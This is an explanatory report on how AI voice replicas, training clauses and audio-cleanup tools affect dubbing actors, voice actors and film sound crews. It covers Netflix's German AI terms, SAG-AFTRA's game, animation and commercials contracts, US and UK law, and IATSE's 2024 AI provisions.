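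Spirit Legal, a law firm hired by the voice actors' association VDS, argued that the fourth term could undermine the protections in the second and third, according to heise's *Netflix Dubbing*. For example, Netflix could train a system on recordings of 500 German actors and use it to produce a new voice that resembles none of them. If that voice counts as made "from" all the recordings, Netflix needs 500 consents, and the third term gives actors strong protection. If training doesn't count, Netflix needs none, because every actor has already agreed to the training. The agreement leaves the consent rules for replicas and synthetic voices "unaffected", but doesn't settle which reading is right. Spirit Legal considers the fourth term invalid, partly because unclear standard contract terms can be struck out under German law.

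BFFS commissioned its own opinion from copyright expert Artur-Axel Wandtke, who concluded that Spirit Legal had relied on incorrect legal premises and that the agreement improves the actors' position. Each side paid for the opinion that supports it, and no court has yet ruled on the term.

### The boycott and its cost

German voice actors began refusing Netflix work in early January 2026, according to heise's *Dispute over AI clause*. The refusals affect Netflix's own productions and exclusive titles, since films it licenses from others often already have a German dub. Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) describes the boycott as grassroots. Some dubbing professionals also started a petition called "Art before AI" (Fontana, *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists*, 2026). Murray reports for Reuters that Netflix wrote to the actors saying their concerns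 came from a misunderstanding.

Netflix has a lot to lose if foreign titles become harder to watch. Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing* (2026) cites Netflix figures that put non-English titles at over a third of viewing in the second half of 2025. Well-known dubbing actors should also have some bargaining power, because German audiences are used to a particular voice for each star.

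That power has turned out to be limited. In August, tv-media.at's *Ärger mit Netflix* reported that Natascha Geisler, the German voice of Jennifer Lopez, had refused the AI term and lost the part. In November, *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reported that Netflix had replaced the German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* because of the dispute. Some titles have come out with no German soundtrack, according to *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議* (林, 2026).

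The boycott of Netflix has mostly moved work from one actor to another. An actor who refuses to sign loses the fee and any later payments, a colleague who signs gets the part, and Netflix still gets recordings it can use for AI. BFFS has criticised the boycott for this reason, and also argues that refusing to work won't stop AI and could damage the German dubbing industry.

BFFS has more than 4,300 members and the VDS has fewer than 700. But BFFS represents actors of every kind, while the VDS admits only professional voice actors, so these figures don't show that most dubbing actors support the union's position. Prominent dubbing actors have also spoken in favor of the agreement. Marcus Off, the German voice of Johnny Depp, says that without BFFS there would be no AI rules with Netflix.

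In September the VDS also said that it had asked Germany's competition regulator to examine whether Netflix was abusing its market position, and it is supporting a complaint by several actors to the Berlin data protection authority (mobiFlip, *Netflix unter Druck*, 2026). The request to the regulator bears on the boycott's weakness, because an actor who refuses has nowhere else to work if a few large buyers all insist on similar terms.

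### More pay, same AI terms

In November 2026 Netflix and BFFS agreed on higher payments for successful titles from 1 January 2027. *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* (Schock, 2026), which takes its figures from the trade news service DWDL, reports that the yearly pot will rise from €475,000 to €750,000. The 15 most successful series will get 82.5 per cent of it, and the 15 most successful films the rest. Netflix will also pay employer's contributions to a pension fund for the dubs it commissions.

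The series' share comes to €618,750, an average of €41,250 for each of the 15 series. The most successful series gets about €71,000. If 50 actors shared that equally, each would receive €1,420, which is a welcome addition to a fee but wouldn't make up for losing a regular part. Actors in series ranked below the top 15 get nothing from the pot.

The AI terms are the same as in 2025, so actors who refused to sign in January still have the same reason to refuse. BFFS also has an agreement with Disney on further payments for German dubs (BFFS, 2025). In a letter about a planned law requiring streaming services to invest in German production, BFFS asked the government to focus the rules on human dubbing work. Such a rule could protect jobs that a consent clause can't, because it would give platforms a reason to hire people even when they had the right to use AI.

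### Who owns a dubbing actor's voice

A court may soon have to decide whether past AI training on dubbing actors' recordings was legal. Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, plans to sue Netflix by the end of 2026, according to a dpa-AFX report carried by BÖRSE ONLINE. German residents can ask companies what personal data they hold on them, and Klemm's side says Netflix's answer shows it had already trained AI systems on his recordings without his knowledge. His lawyer says nobody asked or paid Klemm. Netflix didn't comment on the planned suit but said that its use of AI complies with the law.

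The case could matter more than the argument over the 2025 terms. If the court decides that training requires consent, Netflix will have to rely on the disputed term for newer recordings and may have no permission for older ones. If it decides that training doesn't require consent, actors who refuse to sign are giving up work to withhold permission that Netflix doesn't need. The term's wording, "where consent is necessary", allows for both outcomes.

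German dubbing actors have a clearer right when a copy sounds like them. Manfred Lehmann, best known as the German voice of Bruce Willis, sued a YouTuber who had used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. The YouTuber, who had 190,000 subscribers and an online shop, argued that he had bought the AI voice and could use it, particularly for satire (The IPKat, *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning*, 2025). On 20 August 2025 the court found for Lehmann. According to Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator (Regional Court Berlin II)*, the court reasoned that the general right of personality includes a right to one's own voice, and that much of the public would have taken the imitation for Lehmann. PPC Land reports that the YouTuber had to pay him €4,000.

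The ruling helps dubbing actors whose voices the public recognises. It does much less for the hundreds who play shopkeepers and police officers, because few viewers would recognise their voices. It also doesn't help anyone whose recordings train a system that produces a new voice. For those actors, the third term of the Netflix agreement offers more protection than the ruling, provided that Spirit Legal's reading of the fourth term is wrong.

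The best-known case in France is that of Alain Dorval, the French voice of Sylvester Stallone for decades. In *An Actor Died. Months Later... His Voice Came Back*, Elmarhar (2026) writes that technology recreated Dorval's voice months after his death. Elmarhar names no film or company and doesn't report what became of the recreation, so the account is weak evidence that any finished dub has used it. But it raises the same economic question as Val Kilmer's AI voice. When a dubbing actor dies, another actor normally takes over dubbing the star, and a clone of the first actor's voice would remove that job for as long as the star kept making films.

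## Union agreements and laws for games, animation, commercials and freelance voice work

SAG-AFTRA's film and television agreement doesn't cover most voice acting. Games, cartoons and advertisements have their own union contracts, and freelancers who narrate training videos from home studios often have none. The contracts differ most on when a company needs an actor's consent to use a replica, what it pays, whether it may train AI on the recordings, and what happens to replicas during a strike.

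### The strike over game voices

SAG-AFTRA members stopped working for the largest game companies in July 2024, after more than 18 months of talks stalled over AI. Members could not act or sing for those companies or authorise them to use their voices, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). Developers that accepted the union's AI terms could still hire members, and they signed more than 120 such contracts during the strike, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Game-Makers Eagerly Sign on to Agreements*.

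The union used that number to argue that its terms were reasonable. The number is fair evidence that many developers could accept the terms, but a big publisher, whose games may need tens of thousands of lines, has much more to gain from replicas than a small studio does.

The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and on 9 July members ratified a new agreement by 95.04 per cent to 4.96, as TRT World reported. The agreement covers companies such as Activision, Electronic Arts and Take 2, and runs until 31 October 2028. Minimum pay rose by 15.17 per cent immediately and rises by a further 3 per cent each November from 2025 to 2027, for a total increase of about 26 per cent.

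### When a game company needs consent

The agreement applies to a "vocal digital replica", software that can generate new lines in a particular actor's voice. According to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's account of the full text, a company that wants to use one needs the actor to sign a separate consent or a specific rider. It also has to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, including any profanity or racial slurs. When it first hires the actor, the company normally can't ask for consent to use the replica in future games, though Slator notes an exception for a planned franchise.

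Noise reduction and changes to pitch or timing need no consent. The companies' *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), which the union published in May, also exempted alterations that left a line "substantially as scripted, performed, and/or recorded". That phrase makes the film contract unclear about swapped words, and game actors face the same uncertainty if it survived into the final text.

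The two sides fought hardest over which voices the rules should cover. The companies wanted the rules to apply only when the output was identifiable as the actor. The union preferred a test based on a company's ordinary business records, such as the actor's contract, which it argued could show whose voice a replica came from (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

If an actor spends a day growling as a swamp monster and the company trains a model on the recordings to make more growls, the records would show whose growls they were, but few players could name the actor by listening. The ratified agreement requires the output to be "objectively identifiable" as the performer, so the companies largely won this argument. The actor could reply that the definition includes being identifiable in the role of a character, and players may well recognise the monster. Davis+Gilbert, another law firm, warns in *SAG-AFTRA's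 New Video Game Agreement* (2025) that "objectively identifiable" has no clear definition, and expects disagreements with the union.

### What a replica costs a game company

A company that uses a vocal replica pays the actor one session fee for every 300 lines it generates, according to Slator. A line averages ten words, or it can be a single sound such as a grunt. One session fee covers about 3,000 words, and an actor whose character has 1,200 generated lines earns four session fees. Whether this pays more than recording in person depends on how many lines the actor records per session. At 200 lines per session, the same work would take six sessions and earn six fees.

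Some games now generate speech during play so that a character can answer whatever a player says, which means nobody can count the lines in advance. The companies' May proposal set a minimum of 7.5 times scale for this use, and Davis+Gilbert confirm that the ratified agreement also has a fixed minimum. At 7.5 session fees, the actor gets the same as for 2,250 lines written in advance. If a thousand players each hear three lines, the game has passed that number, so the flat payment is cheap for a popular game unless the actor's agent negotiates a higher one.

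Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must tell the actor which characters used the replica and how it calculated the payment. Film actors could benefit from a similar right. Under the companies' proposal, though, an arbitrator could only award money.

### Training and strikes in games

The companies' May proposal had no rule against training AI on game recordings, and neither law firm describes one in the ratified text. Davis+Gilbert add that a new performance made from an actor's likeness appears to be exempt if nobody can identify the actor in it. A company could then use years of recordings to build a stock of generic voices for guards and shopkeepers. The Netflix agreement gives German dubbing actors a stronger right on this point, at least in its written terms.

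During a strike, actors' consent to new lines made with their replicas lapses. Slator describes this as automatic, while GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* says performers can choose to suspend consent. Under the companies' proposal, consent would lapse automatically for games under strike, and an actor working on any other game could suspend it in writing.

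The important exception is a replica already used for conversations with players in a released game. The actor can't withdraw that voice, so the company can keep using it to generate new dialogue while the actor is on strike.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, while the strike was still on, Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to *Fortnite* that could talk with players. Software wrote his replies and spoke them in a copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the previous September, and his family had agreed to the use of his voice. Players soon got Vader to swear, and Epic quickly released a fix.

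SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that polices bargaining between employers and unions. The complaint was against Llama Productions, the Epic Games subsidiary that signs the union's contracts. The union said it supported the right of performers and their estates to license a voice, but objected that the company had replaced union work without notice or bargaining. It pointed out that other actors had been imitating James Earl Jones's Darth Vader in games for years.

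The Jones family's consent didn't help those actors, who had no claim to the voice and were hired because Jones himself was unavailable or too expensive. Epic's best argument was that a copy of Jones was closer to what players wanted than an impression of him, but this didn't address the union's complaint, which was about whether the employer had to bargain first.

The two sides reached a tentative deal on the game contract, which covers Llama Productions among other companies, within a month of Vader's launch. The dispute over Vader may have influenced the terms. The companies' proposal from a week before the launch set no minimum pay for replicas made from recordings outside the game contract, a category that would include a copy based on Jones's film work. According to Davis+Gilbert, the ratified agreement applies the minimum for live speech to such replicas too. The two sides were still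 bargaining over many other points, so the timing only suggests a connection.

The new terms might still not have covered this Vader. They apply to outside replicas only if the performer had a job under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years, so a star who retired or died long ago would not qualify. TheWrap's *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the union had already accepted this limit in its counter-offer of 2 May. Where the terms do apply, the minimum payment goes to whoever controls the voice, and the sound-alike still gets nothing.

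### Television animation

SAG-AFTRA's first AI rules for cartoons came in an agreement that members ratified in March 2024, with 95.52 per cent in favour. The agreement covers July 2023 to June 2026 and adapts the AI terms of the 2023 film contract. It specifies that a voice actor is a human being, and it requires producers to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before they use a synthetic voice in an actor's place.

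The animation agreement also uses business records to attribute a replica to an actor, a test that the union failed to get for games. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 comparison cites the agreement as its model for this test. The test matters in cartoons because a character, such as a squeaking squirrel, may sound nothing like the actor's ordinary voice. A producer who clones the character's voice can't easily avoid the rules by pointing out that difference.

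SAG-AFTRA members approved the next TV animation agreement on 29 October 2026 with about 95 per cent of the vote (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). It lasts until 30 June 2030 and raises pay by 3 per cent a year. It also adds the gains from the 2026 film contract while keeping the special rules for animation (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*).

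If those gains carried over unchanged, the film contract's rules on scripted lines, replica pay, AI training and strikes now apply to cartoons too.

The film contract's exemptions may harm actors more in animation than in live action. Animators usually work to voices recorded in advance, and the script keeps changing as the animation develops, so actors return for short sessions to record new lines. If "an adjustment in dialogue" needs no consent, producers could use a cloned voice instead of holding some of those sessions.

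Some well-known cartoons are outside this agreement. Nickelodeon negotiates its own contract with SAG-AFTRA for series such as *The Loud House*.

### Commercials

Advertisers and SAG-AFTRA agreed their 2025 commercials contract without a strike, which *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus et al., 2025) describes as rare when AI is in dispute. The contract runs until 31 March 2028, and its memorandum (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) has the most detailed replica rules of the three contracts.

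An advertiser must get the performer's written consent to a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do. It should try to ask 48 hours ahead. If it asks only on the day and the performer refuses, it can send the performer home but must pay for the day. It can also get consent at the start for later commercials that promote the same product line for the same advertiser and go into production within the period when the first commercial may run, normally two years.

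In the memorandum's example, a performer has agreed that her replica may float to show how light a yogurt is. The advertiser can later put the replica on a magic carpet without asking her again, because that is still floating. It needs new consent to have the replica speak a voice-over, because she agreed only to appear on camera.

In the same example, the advertiser may add an echo to the performer's voice without asking, but needs her consent to use the replica to give her a different accent. An actor whose Hungarian vowels were altered this way in an advert would therefore have clearer protection than the film contract gives for the same change in a film like *The Brutalist*.

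A performer whose replica generates a performance receives 1.5 session fees for each commercial, plus the same payments for airing it as if she had come in. The advertiser may count one of the session fees towards the airing payments. If those come to five session fees, the performer gets

1.5 + 5 − 1 = 5.5 session fees

A performer who appears in person earns one session fee, so a replica costs the advertiser half a session fee more. The advertiser can still save on the studio and crew, or make a commercial with a performer who is busy elsewhere, but it can't save on the performer's fee. The exception is a performer whose negotiated fee is already high enough to cover the extra work.

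Advertisers may not train generative AI on work done under the contract, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. The rule covers old recordings as well as new ones. Only the union can consent, so an individual performer can't permit training, or refuse it if the union agrees to a deal. There is also a gap in enforcement, because an advertiser that transfers the rights in a commercial isn't responsible for what the new owner does with it.

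Any strike over the commercials contract suspends consent to make new performances with a replica. Advertisers must delete a replica when their right to keep it ends, and certify the deletion to the performer within 90 days.

The contract also covers invented, or "synthetic", performers. An advertiser may not use one mainly to save money. If a synthetic performer appears in a commercial alongside a human on camera, the advertiser must contribute to the union's benefit plans, based on 1.5 session fees. If a commercial has only synthetic performers, the two sides negotiate the contribution, "if any". This weaker rule seems to apply to a radio spot with one AI narrator. The voice actor who might have had the job does not receive the money directly in either case.

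| | Video games | Television animation | Commercials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Separate written consent; the voice must be identifiable | Mostly as in the film contract; business records can show whose voice it is | Written consent to a described use; more consent for a new accent |
| Pay for a replica | One session fee per 300 lines; a fixed minimum for live speech | Mostly as in the film contract | 1.5 session fees per commercial, plus airing payments |
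| Training AI | No known limit | Probably notice and talks if a producer licenses performances | Only with the union's consent |
| Strike | Consent lapses, except for live speech already in a game | Probably no use that requires consent | Consent lapses for new performances |

### Deals with voice companies

SAG-AFTRA has also signed agreements with companies that make or sell AI voices. In January 2024 it announced one with Replica Studios, which supplied voices to game developers. According to Game Developer, Replica had to get an actor's consent, pay for creating the copy of their voice and for its use during development, and delete the copy when the project or contract ended. The union called the deal a one-year experiment.

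Many voice actors reacted angrily to the deal. The union's announcement said that affected members of the voice-over community had approved it, but Steve Blum, who has voiced hundreds of game characters, replied online that nobody he knew of had done so. SAG-AFTRA answered in a letter to members that the committee negotiating the game contract had been deeply involved and had backed the deal unanimously. Both accounts can be true, since the committee included only a small part of the profession. The union also admitted that the terms would inform its talks with the big game companies, so the members who complained had reason to think that the deal might shape a later contract, even though they hadn't voted on it.

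The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) prepared *Replica Studios AMA* (2024) for a question-and-answer session it arranged about the agreement. Dennis Staroselsky worries that, in loop groups, actors who sell their voices take work from those who don't, and better consent terms couldn't resolve that. The union answers that companies will make synthetic voices with or without the union, so its members are better off with a contract. That seems right for the actor who signs, but it doesn't help the colleague who would otherwise have been hired.

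The agreement with Ethovox, a company run by voice actors, was announced in October 2024. It covered a general voice model that Ethovox wanted to build from members' recordings. Participating members would get a session fee and then a share of revenue for as long as the model used their voices, and the model was not to reproduce any single performer. The agreement pays performers for training, which the game contract doesn't seem to do. But the revenue share is worth something only if Ethovox finds customers, and large rivals have built similar models without paying voice actors this way.

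SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Interactive* explains that actors in low-budget games consent to a replica project by project. If a developer goes bankrupt and sells its assets, the buyer has to ask the actor again before using the voice in a new project.

### What a freelance licence is worth

An actor without a union contract can license a cloned voice through an online platform, which typically pays according to how much speech customers generate. At an illustrative royalty of 3 cents per 1,000 characters, and counting six characters to a word, the 3,000 words that earn a game actor one session fee would bring in about 54 cents. Customers would have to generate more than five million words for the actor to earn $1,000. A popular voice might reach that total without taking any more of the actor's time, but most voices on a platform with thousands of them won't.

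Union productions can also use voice replicas licensed through platforms. Under the companies' proposal for games, an employer didn't need separate consent from the actor if an authorised third party supplied the replica, and Davis+Gilbert list the same exception in the ratified agreement. The company and the platform negotiate the price, except for live speech. The union's minimum for 300 lines won't apply, so an actor who accepts a platform's standard terms should check whether they permit use in games.

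### State laws and federal bills

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, can void a contract clause that lets a company replace a performer with a digital replica. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025) lists three conditions:

- the replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person
- the clause has no reasonably specific description of the intended uses
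- neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer.

A clause is unenforceable only if all three conditions are met. If a freelancer without a lawyer signs a clause that describes the use in reasonable detail, the clause stands even if it pays $50, because the law sets no minimum fee. If she has a lawyer who negotiates badly, a vague clause may stand too. The law's main effect is to make companies put their plans in writing, so a careful freelancer can refuse them. New York passed a very similar law that took effect on the same date.

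Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, deals with people who copy a voice without a contract. It protects a voice, real or simulated, that is readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person. Suppliers can also be liable for tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies. The law helps country singers most, since a narrator whom nobody can name from a recording would have trouble meeting the test.

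New York enacted a law in December 2025 that requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, but it exempts audio advertisements, so it does not help radio voice actors.

The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone the right to control digital replicas of their own voice and likeness, and would let heirs keep that right after death. Neither it nor the other federal bills on replicas and AI labelling that NAVA listed for its members in January 2024 had become law by the end of 2025. Until Congress acts, a voice actor's rights depend heavily on which state's law applies.

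### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They say the buyers told them the recordings were for research or internal tests. The buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells AI voices, and Lehrman later heard what he recognised as his own voice on a podcast about AI and Hollywood. The two actors sued Lovo in 2024.

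In July 2025 J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed most of the actors' federal claims. Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it, so a new sentence in a cloned voice doesn't copy anything copyright protects. Trademark law didn't fit either, since it mainly protects signs that identify a product's maker. The judge let the actors continue under New York's civil rights law, which bars commercial use of a living person's voice without written consent, and for breach of contract and deceptive business practices. Sage could also pursue a copyright claim over the use of her actual recordings.

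The decision settled only which claims could go ahead, but it helped New York actors because it treated an older state law as broad enough to cover AI copies of voices. An actor in a state without such a law would have had to rely largely on the contract, and many Fiverr buyers never sign a detailed one.

Other cases have ended in private settlements. Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, sued TikTok in 2021 after recordings she had made for a translation project were used for the app's computer voice. The audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued ElevenLabs in 2024. Settlements may pay the people who sued, but they give other actors no ruling to rely on.

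### Equity in Britain

No British statute protects a voice as such. Performers' rights cover recordings of a performance, so a company may break the law if it copies a recording without permission, but may not if it imitates the voice. Performers can also use data protection law, and Equity, their union, has used it to ask companies what data they hold on its members.

Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice actor, found in 2025 that the train company ScotRail was making announcements with an AI voice based on recordings she had made for the speech company ReadSpeaker. She said she had never knowingly agreed to this, and Equity supported her. ReadSpeaker said her contract covered it. Like Standing, she had recorded her voice for one purpose and heard the result used for another.

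Equity's largest AI dispute is over film and television. Its talks with Pact, which represents independent producers, had not produced terms it would accept, so in December 2025 it asked more than 7,000 members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set. Three-quarters voted, and 99 per cent of those said they would refuse. This was an indicative ballot, which tests opinion but gives no legal protection to members who refuse. It did show producers that a formal ballot would probably succeed.

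Scans record faces and bodies, so the threat to refuse them worked best for on-camera actors. Voice actors have no similar chance to refuse, because an ordinary recording session gives a company everything it needs to copy their voices.

### Voice actors with no protection

None of these rules protects actors who lose work to an AI voice that isn't modeled on their own. A company that licenses one willing narrator's voice, or generates a voice that resembles nobody, doesn't need consent from the actors it would otherwise have hired. The commercials contract comes closest to addressing this by charging advertisers for using synthetic performers, but it applies only to advertisers that work with the union.

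Most of the rules also do little for actors whom listeners can't identify, including those who voice minor characters in games and many who read safety instructions, telephone menus and online courses. Freelancers in this kind of work generally can't bargain together for a minimum rate, because US competition law treats independent contractors who fix prices much like competing businesses. They can ask for a clause that forbids AI training and voice cloning, but a client who pays $400 for an afternoon's recording can usually hire someone else who won't ask for one.

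## How the work of sound crews changes

The consent rules that protect some actors don't cover the work of sound crews. If audio cleanup software makes an ADR session unnecessary, the mixer who would have recorded it loses the booking, and the producer doesn't have to ask or pay anyone.

### Which tasks shrink, grow or move

In *Facing the Future*, a May 2025 article in the Motion Picture Editors Guild's magazine, Catoline describes how the sound editor Matt Klimek ran indecipherable dialogue through new software and got clean lines back. "It was like witchcraft," Klimek said. The guild is the branch of IATSE, the film crews' union, that represents picture editors, sound editors and other post-production workers. The guild's technology committee had already rated dialogue editors' work as high risk in a 2023 report.

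Software may take over more of dialogue editors' work than noise removal. Smart Post also uses it to flag damaged recordings, line up the boom and lavalier recordings, and find alternate takes that the picture department didn't send over. Brad Semenoff's search through other takes for a usable word is similar work. But editors have more to check, because a tool may change a word or the actor's voice. Smart Post tells clients, if they ask, which AI tools it used, and gives them before-and-after clips.

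Sound designers on a Production Expert podcast argue that tools like Adobe's remove what makes a voice distinctive and that producers should treat them as a backup. They were discussing audio production in general, not film, but the voice similarity scores that Rong and colleagues measured for Adobe's tool support their criticism.

Picture editors also do some of the audio cleaning. Beier (2026), in *iZotope Photon*, recommends a new program from the maker of RX to picture editors who know little about audio. It has twelve AI models for separating sounds and removing noise, and an editor can use it "without asking the sound department to reconstruct history". On a film with a sound department, the dialogue editor would normally start again from the original recordings, so the picture editor's version only improves the rough cut. A small production may use that version in the finished film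 and may never hire a dialogue editor.

AI audio tools reduce the number of lines that ADR supervisors need to re-record for technical reasons, but not the number that directors want changed. In Flawless's *AI Is Changing How Directors Think. Editors Need To Adapt*, a former film editor who now works for the company estimates that each feature they edited had about 100 new lines of dialogue. Flawless sells software for changing lines, so it benefits from a high estimate.

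The company's program, DeepEditor, applies visual dubbing to lines in the film's original language. The picture editor Kevin Tent told an audience at a trade show in April 2026 that he could use a better reading from an off-camera take and match the actor's lips on screen to it, with the shot ready in about an hour. He called this a sort of "on camera ADR" and expected it to create much more work for editors (Giardina, 2026, *NAB Show Signals a “Maturity” in AI*).

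If the line comes from another take, the production needs no ADR session. But DeepEditor also lets a production rewrite lines it would once have left alone because the actor was facing the camera, and someone has to speak the new words. The makers of the comedy *Playdate* (2025) used it to replace vulgar lines with milder jokes, because Amazon would distribute the film only with a lower rating. Giardina doesn't report who spoke the new lines, but if the actors recorded them, the software created work for an ADR mixer.

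Sound and picture departments may compete for visual dubbing work. Catoline reports that the guild could add it to sound editors' duties, under the title "Vubbing Editor". Klimek says that speech-generation tools such as Respeecher and ElevenLabs have "landed firmly in the audio department".

Re-recording mixers spend somewhat less time on preparation. Smart Post's software suggests initial levels and tone settings, and another of its tools analyses the echo in a production recording so that the mixer can apply it to an ADR line. The final mix is harder to shorten because the director is in the room making choices. The guild's committee expects jobs with a lot of director and producer contact to be safer for now.

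### Are ADR mixers getting fewer bookings?

Klimek said in 2025 that there had been "a large reduction" in how long productions book ADR mixers. He sits on the guild's board and probably hears from many members, but he gave no figures and is not an ADR mixer himself. The guild's technology committee cautioned that AI may not be the only cause of members' lost work, and pointed to industry consolidation after the streaming boom.

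Productions have also become scarcer in Los Angeles, where the county has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*. An ADR mixer's bookings depend on two things:

booked hours = number of productions × ADR hours per production

If the number of productions falls by 25 per cent and the ADR hours on each fall by 20 per cent, a mixer's booked hours fall by 40 per cent (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60). The mixer can't tell from the bookings alone how much of the drop was caused by AI. To find out, someone would have to count the ADR hours on each production.

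### One scene, three ways

Suppose two actors talk for two minutes beside a busy road, with ten lines each, and traffic runs under all of it. Respeecher's estimate of an hour in the studio for each finished minute gives two hours of recording for ADR. The other times here are assumptions:

- Cleaning by hand takes the dialogue editor 15 minutes a line.
- With AI, the editor spends three minutes a line running the tool and checking the result, and four stubborn lines still need 15 minutes each by hand.
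- For ADR, the supervisor spends an hour on the cue sheet and then attends the session. The ADR mixer needs half an hour to set up. An editor spends nine minutes on each new line, fitting it to the lips and laying background sound under it.
- The re-recording mixer needs half an hour for cleaned lines and an hour for ADR.

| Hours of crew time | Cleaned by hand | Cleaned with AI | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
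| Dialogue editor | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| ADR supervisor | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| ADR mixer | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Re-recording mixer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 5.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

Who loses work depends on what the production would have done without the tool. If the dialogue editor could have cleaned the recording by hand, the editor loses three hours of work and nobody else is affected. If the traffic was too loud for that, the tool saves seven hours of work, of which the ADR supervisor and ADR mixer together lose 5.5 and the dialogue editor loses one.

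The tool is worth trying even when it will probably fail. If it fails, the production has spent two extra hours and still needs ADR, for a total of 11.5. With a probability p of success, trying the tool first takes on average

2.5p + 11.5(1 − p) = 11.5 − 9p

hours. This is less than the 9.5 hours of going straight to ADR whenever p is above about 0.22. The dialogue editor can also test a few lines and stop early if the results are bad. Editors therefore have good reason to try the software on scenes that they would once have sent straight to ADR.

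In the example, the scene is the only reason for the session. If both actors have to come in anyway to record rewritten lines, cleaning the scene still saves studio time, but the session still needs setup and a supervisor.

### How sound houses earn money

A sound house charges for its mixing stages, ADR rooms and editing rooms by the hour or day, or quotes a fixed price for a whole film. If a house charged Bleach Productions' rates of £120 an hour for recording and £100 an hour for all the dialogue editor's work in the example, it would bill £500 for cleaning the scene by hand, £540 for two hours of recording plus the editing, and £200 for using the AI tool.

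An ADR room costs money whether or not anyone books it. Suppose rent, equipment and a staff engineer come to £400 a day, and the room is hired out at £120 an hour. Six booked hours would bring in £720 and leave a surplus of £320. Four hours would bring in £480 and leave £80, so losing a third of the bookings would cut the surplus by three-quarters. Below about three hours and twenty minutes a day, the room would lose money.

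A fixed price protects a sound house's income only until clients expect lower quotes, and Smart Post already advertises clean dialogue tracks "built faster". Some clients may also clean the dialogue themselves with a program like Photon. A house could respond by using its ADR room for voice-over or dubbing, or by closing the room. Closing it would cause difficulty when a film like *The Devil Wears Prada 2* has a scene that needs almost complete re-recording.

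There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a sound house that closed, merged or cut its rates because of AI tools. Falling spending on new productions is a more obvious threat. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* projects that US spending on original content will fall by 2 per cent a year, before counting any effect of AI. The decline would total nearly 10 per cent over five years.

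Union pay has risen. IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024) lists minimum wage increases of 7, 4 and 3.5 per cent from August 2024, 2025 and 2026, a combined 15.2 per cent. This gives sound houses a further reason to save hours. A mixer paid the union minimum whose hours have fallen by more than about 13 per cent over that period earns less than before, even without counting inflation.

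### The AI terms crews accepted in 2024

IATSE's three-year agreement with the Hollywood studios covers about 50,000 craftspeople, according to the Los Angeles Times article *What’s in the new IATSE deal?* (2024). It ends on 31 July 2027. Under the AI terms in IATSE's *2024 2027 IA Basic Agreement*, a producer has the right to use new technology and may require employees to use any AI system. An employee can ask to discuss this requirement only if the production schedule allows time, and has no right to refuse it.

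Crews got several protections in return:

- Work done with an AI system stays under the union contract.
- If someone sues over the output, the producer pays for the employee's legal defence. The employee must have followed the producer's AI policies, disclosed the use of AI and not been grossly negligent.
- A joint committee sets up training, both in AI tools and for moving to other jobs.
- Each studio must meet the union every quarter, on request, to identify significant AI systems that it uses or plans to use. The union can send up to eight people, who have to sign confidentiality agreements.
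- A producer can't scan an employee's face or voice without consent, or make that consent a condition of the job. An editor whom a producer asked to supply pronunciation for a voice model, as Dávid Jancsó did on *The Brutalist*, could probably rely on this.

The agreement also bars producers from requiring an employee to provide prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". A producer who told a picture editor to type new lines into a voice generator to avoid booking an ADR mixer would seem to break this rule. *Emerging Technologies*, the Editors Guild's guide for members, reads the rule broadly. It says that an employer can't assign members another job classification's work because an AI tool makes it possible, and it counts audio as a prompt. A picture editor ordered to clean a film's dialogue with an AI tool, so that the producer needn't hire a dialogue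 editor, could therefore complain.

The producer would have good arguments. The agreement lets producers keep using older kinds of AI as they have historically, and noise reduction is an old practice. The rule also doesn't apply to a picture editor who cleans the dialogue without being told to. And if no dialogue editor had been hired, it is hard to show that the tool displaced one.

A side letter requires producers to negotiate over the effects of AI on employees "as required by law" if the union asks. For changes caused by AI, it also extends the "Technological Change" clauses found in many local agreements to the West Coast locals that lacked them. Temporary tests of an AI system don't count as technological change, and the letter doesn't limit how long a temporary test can last.

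In *A Fresh Start*, F. Hudson Miller, the guild's president and a sound editor, calls the 2024 contract the strongest in decades, citing its wage gains and better conditions. Artdaily's *Will AI upend white collar work* stresses that the contract allows studios to require the use of AI. Both descriptions are accurate. Asher Pink, a visual effects editor on the guild's technology committee, told Catoline that the legal protection keeps members from being "the fall guy for reckless use of emerging tech". The protection covers people who still have work using the tool.

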